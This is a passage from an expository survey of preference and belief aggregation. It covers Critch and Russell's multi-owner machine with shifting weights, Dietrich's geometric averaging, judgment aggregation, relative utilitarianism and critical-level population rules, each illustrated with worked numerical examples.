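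The proof has three steps. First, the machine can choose between policies at random at the start, so any mixture of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is also achievable. By geometry, a Pareto optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. Second, Critch imagines a hidden coin that comes up "first owner" with probability w₁. If it does, the first owner's model of the world is true and the machine should maximize the first owner's utility. Otherwise, both the model and the utility function are the second owner's. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum. Third, the machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Bayesian updating changes the probabilities of the two sides, which become the new weights.

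*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a version written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, illustrates the theorem with a cake. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob or cut it in half. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Halving the cake gives each of them 20. If Alice instead gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

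No robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob 27. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving her the cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20 and giving it to him scores 30(1 − r). The robot always gives Alice the cake if r is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and always halves it in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the cake's colour to choose between them, but the person with the lower weight still expects at most 20. If the weights can shift and start out equal, a red cake raises Alice's to 0.9. Giving her the cake then scores 27, while halving it scores 20.

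If the owners share their beliefs, they give the same probability to everything the machine observes, so their weights never change. Critch and Russell's result then reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum, and in this respect it extends his theorem. It doesn't contradict Mongin's impossibility theorem, because the machine has no single set of probabilities. The machine evaluates each owner's interests using that owner's beliefs, even when it has good evidence that one owner is wrong.

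Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine learning conference. They also built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in a simple environment. In one of the reviews the conference published (NIPS, 2018), the reviewer calls the main result theoretical and summarises it as the agent serving the owner whose beliefs are most accurate. This is true only in the long run, and not always even then. After a few observations, the machine usually still gives weight to both owners.

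### Why both expect to gain, and how much one can lose

Critch compares a Pareto optimal machine to someone who settles bets. If Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't, she can ask the machine to favour her if they do and Bob if they don't. Both will be happy with this. If the owners would accept another bet that the machine could settle, its policy isn't yet Pareto optimal.

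Each person also expects to gain influence. With the new driver, Priya thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her weight will rise to 0.75 and a 0.1 chance that it will fall to 0.125, so she expects it to be about 0.69. Marek expects his weight to be 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, which is also about 0.69. These expectations add up to more than 1, so they can't both be accurate. An observer who gave the driver a probability of 0.6, the average of Priya's 0.9 and Marek's 0.3, would expect both weights to stay at 0.5.

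Whenever people disagree about what the machine will observe, each of them expects the rule to increase their influence over the others, because a person's weight rises in the events to which they gave a higher probability than the weighted average of everyone's probabilities. People might therefore accept the rule too easily.

A stakeholder can lose influence quickly. Suppose Priya is certain that the machine is sound and gives each run a 0.9 chance of finishing, while Marek is certain that it is faulty and gives each run a 0.3 chance. Every finished run multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 3. After five in a row, the ratio is 3⁵ = 243 to 1, and Marek's weight is about 0.4 per cent. These weights apply to all later decisions, including those unrelated to the machine.

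Marek loses so much because he gave zero probability to the machine being sound. Suppose instead that Priya gives this a probability of 0.8 and Marek gives it 0.2. They still agree on what a sound or a faulty machine would do. After five finished runs, the probability that Priya gave to this record is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.473, and the probability that Marek gave to it is about 0.120, a ratio of only 3.9 to 1. However many runs finish, the ratio can't go above 0.8/0.2 = 4, because Marek learns from the same runs and soon predicts almost as well as Priya.

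So one disagreement does limited damage to someone who is open to being wrong, but the losses from separate disagreements multiply. If Marek and Priya disagree about five unrelated questions, and each answer favours her by 3 to 1, the ratio is again 243 to 1. This could easily happen with a machine that makes decisions about many subjects for years.

The owners could set a minimum weight for everyone, which would protect Marek from losing all his influence. But whenever the minimum applied, the weights would differ from those the starting ranking requires. The owners could then again face choices like the one about the driver, where both would have preferred, at the start, the rule without a minimum.

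### Whether the agreement justifies the shift

The plan with shifting weights produces a total utility of 1 whether or not the driver works, while the plan with equal weights produces 2 in both cases. In the cake example, the bet gives a total of 30 whatever the colour, and halving the cake gives 40. The owners lose total utility by betting against each other, although each expects the other to bear the loss.

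These are cases of spurious unanimity, like the duel. Suppose Priya and Marek both assign probability p to the driver working. Priya prefers the shifting plan only if p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3, and Marek prefers it only if 1 − p > 2p, or p < 1/3. No value of p would lead both to accept the plan, so it fails the No-Betting-Pareto test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler. The same limits apply to the cake. Critch and Russell's example therefore makes a good case for their rule only to readers who already think unanimous preferences deserve respect when the reasons behind them are incompatible.

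Shifting weights don't always reduce the total value. If the run is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the total is the same whatever the group does, so Priya and Marek can bet on the driver without loss. The objection is strongest when the bet takes a resource away from the person who can use it best.

Critch's partial reply is to assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response. If Alice still disagrees with Bob after learning what he thinks, she isn't simply missing something he knows. This answers the objection from private information. It doesn't answer Mongin's complaint that their reasons contradict each other, because Alice and Bob can understand each other perfectly while at least one of them is wrong.

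Critch admits that the assumption is often unrealistic. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she will want his information before she agrees to a policy, and might give up some of her starting weight to get it. One could ask each owner how their beliefs would depend on the other's, and look for a pair of beliefs that are consistent with each other. But there may be several such pairs, and Critch doesn't know how to choose between them.

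Another reply is that the owners are free to refuse. If two companies share a security system and like a bet that an economist considers foolish, the choice is theirs, and a rule forbidding such bets may lead them to build separate systems. This argument is reasonable for a contract between willing parties, but much weaker for a public system, whose stakeholders haven't negotiated anything and may not know that their past opinions affect how much weight their preferences get.

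### Prediction, need and honesty

The person who predicts badly may also be the one who needs help most. Hayashi briefly mentions that one might blame Grasshopper for failing to foresee how scarce food would be in winter, and he treats this as a question about different beliefs. Suppose that in summer Ant thinks the probability of a hard winter is 0.5, Grasshopper thinks it is 0.1, and they have equal weights. When the winter turns out to be hard, Ant's weight rises to 5/6 and Grasshopper's falls to 1/6. If the last unit of food is worth 1 to Ant and 4 to Grasshopper, who is starving, leaving it with Ant scores 0.83 and giving it to Grasshopper scores 0.67, so Ant keeps it.

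Here Grasshopper's weight falls because he misjudged the weather, whereas the exponential rule reduced it because he had eaten more. Defenders can argue that he would have accepted this in summer, when he thought a hard winter was unlikely and expected to gain from a mild one. His earlier agreement would then be the only reason to give him less now, and Hayashi doesn't consider that sufficient.

Bad predictions don't always come from carelessness. Some people have less education or less access to information, and a rule that reduces their weight whenever they are wrong favours those who were already better informed. Knowing each other's beliefs doesn't solve this problem if Marek can't tell whose judgment to trust.

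The rule also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose Priya knows that Marek will truthfully report 0.3, and she tells the machine that her probability is 0.62 instead of 0.9. Leaving out the equal starting weights, if the driver works, her run scores 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 and Marek's scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If it fails, hers scores 0.38 × 2 = 0.76 and his scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She gets the run in both cases, and Marek gets nothing. By her true beliefs, this is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 to her, while telling the truth is worth only 0.9.

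Critch's theorem assumes that everyone's beliefs are known, and he lists misreporting among the problems it leaves unsolved. He expects that owners might lie about their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. They might also exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement, to negotiate a higher starting weight. An actual machine would probably have to learn both beliefs and utilities from what people say and do, and people who understood the rule could adjust their behaviour to their own advantage.

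The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. Each owner will also compare the policy with what they could get without the other, and some Pareto optimal policies leave an owner worse off than that. Even with fixed starting weights, several policies may tie, as they do under equal weights in Diamond's coin-toss example. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to break such ties and let the owners aim for a particular division. A preference for the coin toss would then come from the adjustment, since the weighted sum doesn't provide one.

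Finally, the loser of a bet has a reason to back out. Once the driver turns out to work, Marek would gain 2 if the group went back to equal weights, and Priya would lose only 1. They no longer disagree about the driver, so an outsider who considered only the present would side with Marek. Critch and Russell say that explicit bets could make contracts more attractive, provided that the owners remain willing to honour the contract after the bets are settled. They also note that owners usually still exist after they build a machine and may keep some control over it, which their model leaves out. If Marek can switch the machine off or change its weights, Priya may have little reason to rely on the promise that made the bet attractive to her.

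### Evidence about whose values count

As the hidden coin in the proof suggests, the weights also behave like the machine's beliefs about which owner is right, both about how the world works and about what is worth wanting. If the cake is red, the machine becomes more confident in Alice's model of the world and acts as though it had also learned that her interests matter more.

Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, because people usually consider it a mistake to mix questions of fact and value this way. The coin is a mathematical device, and the model gives no reason to treat Alice's prediction as evidence about what anyone deserves. But he speculates that the reading might explain why some people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions. If a person's mind contains several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, and roughly follows a Pareto optimal policy for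 all of them, a change in the outlooks' weights might feel like discovering a moral truth.

This reading makes the rule harder to defend when it is applied to a group of people. Priya's success in predicting how a driver would behave is a good reason to ask her about drivers, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to count her interests three times as much as Marek's. The only reason to do that is that both of them would have wanted the bet.

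### Equal treatment once the facts are known

When the driver works, Priya's weight becomes 0.75, and the group is no longer indifferent between 1 unit for her and 1 unit for Marek, so the rule violates anonymity from then on. It also violates anonymity over whole histories if the records contain only utilities, because the records (1, 0) and (0, 1) get different scores. The rule is impartial only if the records also include what each person believed. If Priya and Marek had swapped both priors and utilities, their weights would have been swapped too.

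A different formula wouldn't avoid the conflict, which is much like the one over the matched and crossed plans. If the group must treat a unit for Priya and a unit for Marek as equally good whether or not the driver works, dynamic consistency requires the group to be indifferent at the start to who gets the unit in each case. But Priya and Marek both prefer that she gets the unit if the driver works and he gets it if the driver fails, so the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer that too.

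Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, prove a similar impossibility for rules that only choose options and don't rank all of them. In their example, Jeremy and John can work at a laboratory or a café. In sunny weather, Jeremy gets 1 at the laboratory and 0 at the café, while John gets 0 and 1. In rain, the utilities are the other way round. The rule has to satisfy four conditions:

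- It always chooses at least one option.
- Swapping the two people's utilities doesn't change what it chooses.
- If some options are best for everyone, it chooses only from those.
- If it would choose an option in both kinds of weather, it must also choose that option before anyone knows the weather, whatever probabilities the two people have.

The rainy situation is the sunny one with the people swapped, so the rule must choose the same options in both. If the café is one of them, the fourth condition requires the rule to choose it before the weather is known as well. But if Jeremy thinks the probability of sun is 0.8 and John thinks it is 0.2, each of them expects 0.8 at the laboratory and 0.2 at the café, so the third condition allows only the laboratory. If the rule instead chooses the laboratory in both kinds of weather, swapping their beliefs produces the same contradiction, so breaking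 ties differently doesn't help.

The impossibility disappears if the fourth condition applies only when people share a probability. Only the equal-weight sum, which Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos name after Jeremy Bentham, then satisfies the four conditions and a continuity condition. The main step of the proof averages the utilities over all rotations of people's names. If the rule chooses an option, it must still choose it after any swap of names and, by consistency, after this averaging. Everyone then has the group's average utility for each option, so the third condition requires the option with the highest average.

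They get the maximin rule, which they name after John Rawls, by changing the fourth condition again. If the rule would choose an option in both kinds of weather, it must also choose that option when each person's utility from each option is the lower of its two values. This version suits people who have no idea how likely each kind of weather is and prepare for the worst.

The fourth condition compares a choice made before the weather is known with choices made afterwards, but the rule has no memory and never updates its weights. Shifting the weights would avoid the conflict by letting the choice on a sunny day depend on who expected sun, but the second condition forbids this. A group that wants to treat Jeremy and John equally whether it is sunny or rainy, and also to keep to its plans, must be willing to overrule them when they agree only because they expect different weather.

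## 2019 to 2026: giving the group one belief and one utility scale

When Priya and Marek disagree about the driver, the group can also form its own probability. If it averages her 0.9 and his 0.3, it starts at 0.6 and updates as it learns more, while the welfare weights stay equal. It plans to give the run to whoever turns out to have the better use for it, and has no reason to change this plan in the morning.

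The group's belief now takes the place of the common prior, so the equal-weight sum is dynamically consistent and treats people equally from every point onward. The drawback is that the group overrules both its members, who at the start prefer the plan with shifting weights.

This rule needs both a way to form the group's belief and a unit of utility that counts the same for everyone. If the group recalculates either the belief or the unit at the wrong moment, the inconsistency can return.

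### Averaging before or after the evidence

Suppose the machine has one fault, in the fan, the cable or the disk. Priya assigns these probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Marek assigns them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A test then shows that the disk is fine. The group can average the two priors and update the result, or it can average Priya's and Marek's probabilities after each has updated.

| Average | Fan, cable, disk before the test | Fan after the test, averaging first | Fan after the test, updating first |
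|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.400, 0.200, 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| Geometric | 0.388, 0.224, 0.388 | 0.634 | 0.634 |

Before the test, the linear average gives the fan a probability of 0.4. Excluding the disk leaves a total of 0.6, so the fan's probability would rise to 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. But after the test, Priya's probability for the fan is 0.75 and Marek's is 0.5, which average 0.625. If the group gains 7 from ordering a new fan when the fan is at fault and loses 13 when the cable is, the order is worthwhile only if the fan's probability is above 0.65. The group would plan to order a fan if the disk passed the test, and then drop the plan after asking Priya and Marek again.

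To take the geometric average, the group multiplies the two probabilities for each part, takes the square root, and divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. Priya's odds on the fan against the cable are 3 to 1 and Marek's are even, so the group's odds are √3 to 1, or about 1.73 to 1. News about the disk doesn't change either person's odds between the fan and the cable, so it doesn't change the group's odds between them either.

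The linear average fails because updating it changes how much each person's belief counts. Priya gave the disk a 0.8 probability of being fine and Marek gave it 0.4, so the updated average counts her belief twice as much as his: 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.667. Weights follow predictions here too, but only the weights on beliefs. Priya gains influence over what the group thinks about the fault, but her interests count no more than before. A group can therefore use linear averaging consistently if it averages once and then updates the result. It becomes inconsistent if it consults its members again and reuses the original belief weights.

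### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks which rules always give the same answer in either order. He assumes that the group and its members all maximise expected utility, and that at least one state is possible in everyone's view. With people's utilities held fixed, he imposes three axioms:

- Dynamic rationality: when everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new ranking is its old ranking conditioned on that event.
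- Minimal Pareto: when everyone has the same probabilities for all events and is indifferent between two prospects, the group is indifferent too.
- Continuity: if people's preferences converge to a limit, the group's ranking converges to its ranking at that limit.

For any finite number of states except two, these axioms hold exactly when

P₀(s) is proportional to P₁(s)^c₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^cₙ

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

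where P₀ and u₀ are the group's probability and utility. The belief weights c₁ to cₙ are not negative and add up to 1. The welfare weights a₁ to aₙ could still be zero or negative, but a stricter version of minimal Pareto makes them positive.

The proof for utility relies on the fact that updating changes beliefs but not utilities. A chain of updates, some run backwards, can turn any set of individual beliefs into any other, so the group's utility function must be the same whether or not people agree on the facts. When they do agree, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it is a weighted sum of their utilities.

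For beliefs, dynamic rationality implies that the group's odds between two states depend only on the members' odds between them. The odds of fan against cable times the odds of cable against disk also equal the odds of fan against disk. The function f that turns individual odds into group odds must therefore satisfy f(xy) = f(x)f(y), and the only continuous functions that do so are products of powers of the individual odds. This argument requires at least three states. With only two, any informative evidence reveals the true state, so even linear averages satisfy the axioms.

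Dietrich also extends the theorem to cases where utilities vary across preference profiles, provided that for each person there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. The weights can then depend on what people value but never on what they believe, so predicting well can't raise Priya's welfare weight.

His main illustration is a new version of the duel, in which the second man might have a superior weapon. Winning is worth 1 to each man. Losing is worth −5 to the first man and 0 to the second, who doesn't mind dying. Both want to fight, and still do after learning that the second man has no such weapon. If the group averages utilities and beliefs linearly, it values the duel at −0.75 at first. After the group learns there is no such weapon, updating its own belief would raise the value to 0.08, but averaging the men's updated beliefs gives −0.19.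 The group would therefore plan to allow the duel if there is no such weapon, but forbid it after learning this. If the group averages beliefs geometrically instead, both methods give 0.01.

With either kind of average, the group initially overrules two men who want to fight. The geometric average also violates the restricted Pareto principle, a weaker condition that requires the group to respect unanimity when people agree on the relevant probabilities. For example, Priya and Marek both give the cable a 0.2 probability of being at fault, yet the group gives it 0.224. Priya and Marek are therefore indifferent between receiving a prize if the cable is at fault and entering a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of the same prize, but the group prefers the first. Dietrich conjectures that the restricted Pareto principle and his own axioms can be satisfied together only if one person determines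 the group's beliefs.

He is willing to give up the restricted principle because people can agree about a probability for incompatible reasons. In his example, everyone thinks Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe the government's advisers said so and were right, while others believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Minimal Pareto avoids such cases by applying only when people agree about everything.

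Geometric averaging also handles private information well. Priya and Marek had each privately ruled out one part of a broken machine as the cause. A geometric average of their beliefs would have given both parts zero probability, and the group would have correctly blamed the memory. A linear average would have given the memory only 4 per cent. But geometric averaging is dangerous when someone is certain and wrong, because any member with a positive belief weight can exclude a state for the whole group by giving it zero probability.

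The geometric average also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the only states are "the cable is at fault" and "something else is at fault", Priya and Marek both give them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and so does the geometric average. If the designer splits the second state into the fan and the disk, the group's probability for the cable rises to 0.224, although nobody has learned anything. A linear average stays at 0.2. Dietrich replies that people often revise their old probabilities when they become aware of finer possibilities, so linear averages aren't robust in practice either. That reply doesn't help much in this example, because Priya and Marek had the finer possibilities in mind from the beginning.

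### Whether the order ought to matter

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that aggregating opinions before updating should not always give the same result as aggregating them afterward. A decision maker consults two experts about a disease. Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. An outbreak then occurs, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. A decision maker who hears only these final opinions might trust both experts equally, but one who also heard the earlier opinions should trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak was unlikely. If the decision maker averages the priors linearly and then updates, the probability of a severe outbreak is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

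Yang therefore requires the orders to agree only if the experts gave the same probability to each state that the evidence excludes, in which case the evidence doesn't indicate who predicts better. In the machine example, a test that ruled out the cable would meet this condition, and the linear average would give the fan a probability of 0.5 in either order. This weaker requirement leads to linear averaging with fixed weights when combined with respect for unanimity and some standard conditions on choice.

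The full requirement leads to dictatorship in Yang's framework. Another of his conditions, monotonicity, requires that if every expert expects at least as much from an option as before, the decision maker must not value it less. Geometric averaging violates monotonicity. If Priya and Marek both switch to probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, each still assigns the cable a probability of 0.2, so neither expects less from a prize that depends on it. But the group's probability for the cable falls from 0.224 to 0.2.

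Yang's objection is convincing for a group that remembers what everyone used to believe, but such a group can update its old average instead of computing a new one. A system that has only current opinions has lost the information about who predicted well. Geometric averaging can't recover that information, but it keeps the system from abandoning its plans whenever it collects opinions again.

### Yes-or-no judgments

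Committees often vote on claims instead of stating probabilities, and the order matters for them too. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, give an example that we can adapt to the research group. Its members vote on three claims, and then learn that the new driver is installed:

| | The new driver is installed | It guarantees a finished run | Tonight's run will finish |
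|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | no, then yes | no | yes |
| Marek | no, then yes | yes | no, then yes |
| Lena | no, then yes | no | no |
| Majority | no, then yes | no | no, then yes |

Marek thinks the driver guarantees success, so he has to change his mind about tonight's run. This creates a new majority for the third claim. But if the group had started from its own earlier verdicts, it would have accepted that the driver is installed and kept the other two verdicts, since they don't conflict with the news, so it would still expect the run to crash.

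Dietrich and List prove that other voting rules have the same problem whenever the claims include three or more that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. Their result covers rules that accept all consistent opinions, respond to them, treat every claim alike, never switch to rejecting a claim because it gains support, and don't leave the decision to a fixed set of people who must all agree. No such rule gives the same verdicts in both orders, whatever reasonable method people use to revise their views. A method counts as reasonable if it makes people accept what they learn, changes nothing if they already accepted it, and keeps their opinions complete and consistent.

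The most practical solution is for the group to vote only on certain premises, here whether the driver is installed and whether it guarantees success. The group derives any conclusions from the results and revises its views in the same way. In this example, it has no opinion about tonight's run in either order, because the premises it accepts don't settle the matter. Dietrich and List acknowledge a drawback, which is that the group might not accept that the run had finished even if it learned this directly, because it derives all its conclusions from premises.

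### Separating the facts from the ethics

One response to these difficulties is to settle how interests count without settling what the group believes. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, considers people who disagree about the laws behind a random process and learn from watching it. His Pareto principle applies only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people update. Priya and Marek's bet on the driver illustrates why one might want this limit, since both like the bet beforehand but one regrets it as soon as the driver has run once. According to Pivato and Tchouante, Pivato's principle makes the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities and doesn't constrain the group's beliefs.

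Pivato and Tchouante get the same result from events on which almost everyone agrees. Suppose Priya expects the machine room to be at about 20 degrees tomorrow and Marek expects 25. If they each spread their probabilities smoothly over the possible temperatures, both will think the fifth decimal place is about equally likely to be even or odd. They will agree even more closely about the tenth. Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can agree on the chances of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

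Their Pareto principle compares sequences of prospects that depend on later and later decimal places. If everyone eventually prefers one sequence's prospects to another's, the group must not eventually prefer the reverse. Under some technical conditions, and if everyone ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way, the group satisfies this principle exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. The temperature each person expects makes no difference in the limit, so the principle can't constrain the group's beliefs. The theorem also covers many people who have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, as long as they value each prospect somewhere between its lowest and highest expected utility.

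A second principle, about beliefs, applies only to prospects with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, so differences in taste play no part. Under this principle, if people have exact probabilities, the group's belief must be a linear average of theirs. A group that reapplies the principle after every piece of evidence faces the problem of the fan and the cable again, but it can accept the first principle without the second.

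Pivato and Tchouante argue that what to believe is a question about evidence and how to weigh interests is a question of ethics, so the same theorem needn't answer both. The research group could then improve its crash forecasting method without renegotiating anyone's welfare weight. But Pivato and Tchouante's first theorem leaves the group a lot of freedom in choosing its probabilities. It would allow the group to give the driver a 0.01 probability of working when Priya says 0.9 and Marek says 0.3, and both of them might reasonably ask how the group chose that number.

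### Setting everyone's scale from 0 to 1

Even with an agreed belief, a weighted sum offers little guidance until someone chooses the weights. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that when there are at least as many people as outcomes, one can usually write any utility function as a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions. Requiring the group's utility function to be such a combination then doesn't rule out any candidates.

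Relative utilitarianism fills this gap with a convention that sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up the results. Brandl derives both this rule and a linear average of people's beliefs from axioms, for groups of at least three people. One axiom, anonymity, makes the weights equal. Another weakens Kenneth Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person orders those two. Suppose option f is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, g is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and h is worth the same amount to both. Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking whether that amount is 0.01 or 0.99, although h looks like the worst option in the first case and the best in the second. Brandl's axiom allows the two rankings to differ.

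Brandl's group averages beliefs linearly, so it should do so only once. It also ignores the beliefs of anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes, so a neutral expert would have no influence on the group's beliefs. A group can use the same utility scale without accepting these features. Dietrich's theorem leaves the welfare weights open, so a group can combine beliefs averaged geometrically with utilities scaled from 0 to 1.

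The scale itself can reverse a plan if the group recalculates it. Suppose the research group has applied for a grant to buy a new computer. If the grant fails, it will buy either a graphics card or more storage:

| | Graphics card | Storage | New computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Marek | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lena | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The group plans to buy the computer if it can, and otherwise the storage. Then the grant fails, leaving only the graphics card and the storage. If the group rescales everyone's utilities over these two options, the card is worth 1 to Priya and Lena, and the storage is worth 1 to Marek. The card now wins 2 to 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. With two options left, everyone who has a preference gives one full point to the option they prefer, so the rule becomes a majority vote.

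Rescaling can also make the group disregard what people have already received. Suppose Priya and Marek each value one finished run at 0.9 and two at 1, runs never crash, and there are two nights to give away. One run each gives a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and two runs for Priya give 1, so the group plans to divide the nights. After Priya's run, another run would add 0.1 for her or 0.9 for Marek. But if the group rescales each person's utilities over the outcomes that are still possible, both gains become 1 and the options tie.

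Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, identify the condition that separates the two versions. They assume the group maximises expected utility, respects the Pareto principle and satisfies anonymity. If the group's ranking may depend on which options are available, but not on preferences over unavailable ones, their remaining axioms lead to scaling utilities over the current options. If removing an option must never change the ranking of the others, the axioms lead to scaling over a fixed set of possible options. Only the fixed scale guarantees that the group will still prefer the storage after the grant fails.

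A case they take from Pearce shows how scaling utilities over a narrow set of options can hide how much more is at stake for one person than for others. Four children in a kindergarten would each get 1,001 toys under one policy and 1,000 under another. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which only the second policy cures. Scaling each child's utility from 0 to 1 over these two policies gives the first a score of 4 and the second a score of 1. If the set also includes, for each of the other four children, a policy under which that child would die, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each of their scales, and the second policy wins.

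Someone must still decide what belongs in the fixed set. In the grant example, including a computer that the group will almost certainly never afford makes storage better than the graphics card, and leaving it out makes the card better. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related rule by Yves Sprumont (2019) because a planner could justify nearly any decision by picking a suitable set of relevant outcomes. Their own fixed set seems open to a milder form of this complaint, since it isn't always obvious which options count as possible. According to Brandl, Sprumont's rule adds up each person's expected utility, calculated from that person's own beliefs, so the group needn't have a single belief. To stay consistent, such a group would again have to adjust its welfare weights based on people's predictions.

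Scaling from 0 to 1 also involves a judgment about whose gains matter. In an example by Peitler and Schlag, a firm charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if it had to set a single price. Under the single price, the students' total benefit, meaning what they would have been willing to pay above the price, falls from $10,000 to $2,500. The adults' benefit rises from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars is higher. If each group's benefit is instead scaled so that 1 is its benefit at a price of zero, the students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. With equally many students and adults, the scaled total is higher under separate prices.

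This protects people whose gains are small in money terms, but it can also exaggerate trivial interests. If Lena's best and worst outcomes differ only by a minor convenience, that difference counts as much as the difference for Priya between finishing a thesis and losing it. The convention gives people an equal say, but it takes a further argument to show that this is equal concern for their welfare.

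Peitler and Schlag also apply their approach to one person's life, treating the self in each period as a separate individual. Suppose someone can consume two units today or two tomorrow, doesn't discount the future, and doesn't care about past consumption. Today's self is indifferent, so a plan made today ranks the options equally. Tomorrow's self prefers to have the units tomorrow, so if both selves count, the Pareto principle favours waiting. Over longer periods the approach gives more weight to later consumption, because earlier selves look forward to it while later selves get nothing from earlier consumption. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether people are indifferent to their past. If they are, a rule that follows only the first day's plan favours one self over the others.

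## Populations that change: theorems from 1998 onward

The theorems so far start from a fixed list of people. Priya, Marek and Lena exist whichever plan their group adopts, so one can ask how each of them fares under either plan. But some choices also affect who will ever live. A policy on schooling, for example, can change how many children people have. (Someone who joins or leaves an AI system exists either way, so that is a different problem.)

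Neither the Pareto principle nor anonymity can settle such choices. The Pareto principle compares a person's utility under two options, but a child who would exist under only one of them has no second utility to compare. Anonymity implies that utilities of (5, 3) and (3, 5) are equally good, but swapping names can't turn a list of two people into a list of three.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the same gap. As Mongin and Pivato point out, maximising the sum of utilities and maximising their average differ only if the population can vary. For a fixed population of three, the average is always a third of the sum, so the two rules rank every pair of options the same way.

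### Total, average and critical-level rules

Economists who study changing populations usually work with lifetime utilities. They give a utility of zero to a neutral life, one that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. The total rule adds up everyone's lifetime utility, and the average rule divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed number α for each person before adding:

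W = (u₁ − α) + … + (uₙ − α)

The critical level α is the utility at which adding a life that affects nobody else makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The total rule is the case where α is zero. Under the average rule, the critical level is the average utility of everyone else, so it rises and falls with how well other people live.

*Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) contains an example in which the rules give different answers. In the year 2100, astronomers discover an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. A very costly programme has an even chance of diverting it.

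| | People (billions) | Average utility | Total utility (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Try, and succeed | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Try, and fail | 10 | 35 | 350 |

Trying to stop the asteroid raises the expected total by 75 billion, to 575 billion, so it is better under the total rule. But it lowers the expected average to 37.5, so letting the asteroid hit is better under the average rule. A critical-level rule subtracts α for each life, and trying adds 5 billion expected lives, so trying is better under that rule only if α is below 15.

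### When chance decides who exists

Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, derived a family of critical-level rules for cases where the size of the population is uncertain. One can write them as

W = Σₛ p(s) × Σᵢ [g(uᵢ(s)) − g(α)]

where p(s) is the probability of state s, the second sum covers only the people alive in that state, and g is an increasing function. If g is a straight line, this is the expected value of the ordinary critical-level rule. If g flattens out at higher utilities, gains for the badly off count more. Grouping the terms by person shows that everyone contributes their probability of existing, multiplied by the amount by which their expected g(u), if they exist, exceeds g(α). Nobody needs a utility for not existing.

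In the 2003 paper, Blackorby and his coauthors reach similar rules by extending the Pareto principle cautiously. They think that a prospect has no expected utility for someone who might not exist, so they apply the principle only to prospects in which the same people are alive in every state. For any other prospect, they assume that the people missing from a state can be added to it at some level of utility without making the prospect better or worse. Suppose two states are equally likely. One person has a utility of 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another has 12 in the first and doesn't exist in the second. If the critical level is 5, the prospect is as good as one in which the second person lives at 5 in the second state. Their expected utilities are then 15 and 8.5, and subtracting 5 for each person gives the prospect a value of 13.5.

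Blackorby and colleagues also consider critical levels that may depend on the number of people and their utilities. Their other conditions allow the critical level to be a multiple of average utility plus a constant. But Blackorby and colleagues also require that the critical level never be negative, and since average utility can take any value, the multiple must be zero. The critical level can therefore depend on the number of people but not on their utilities.

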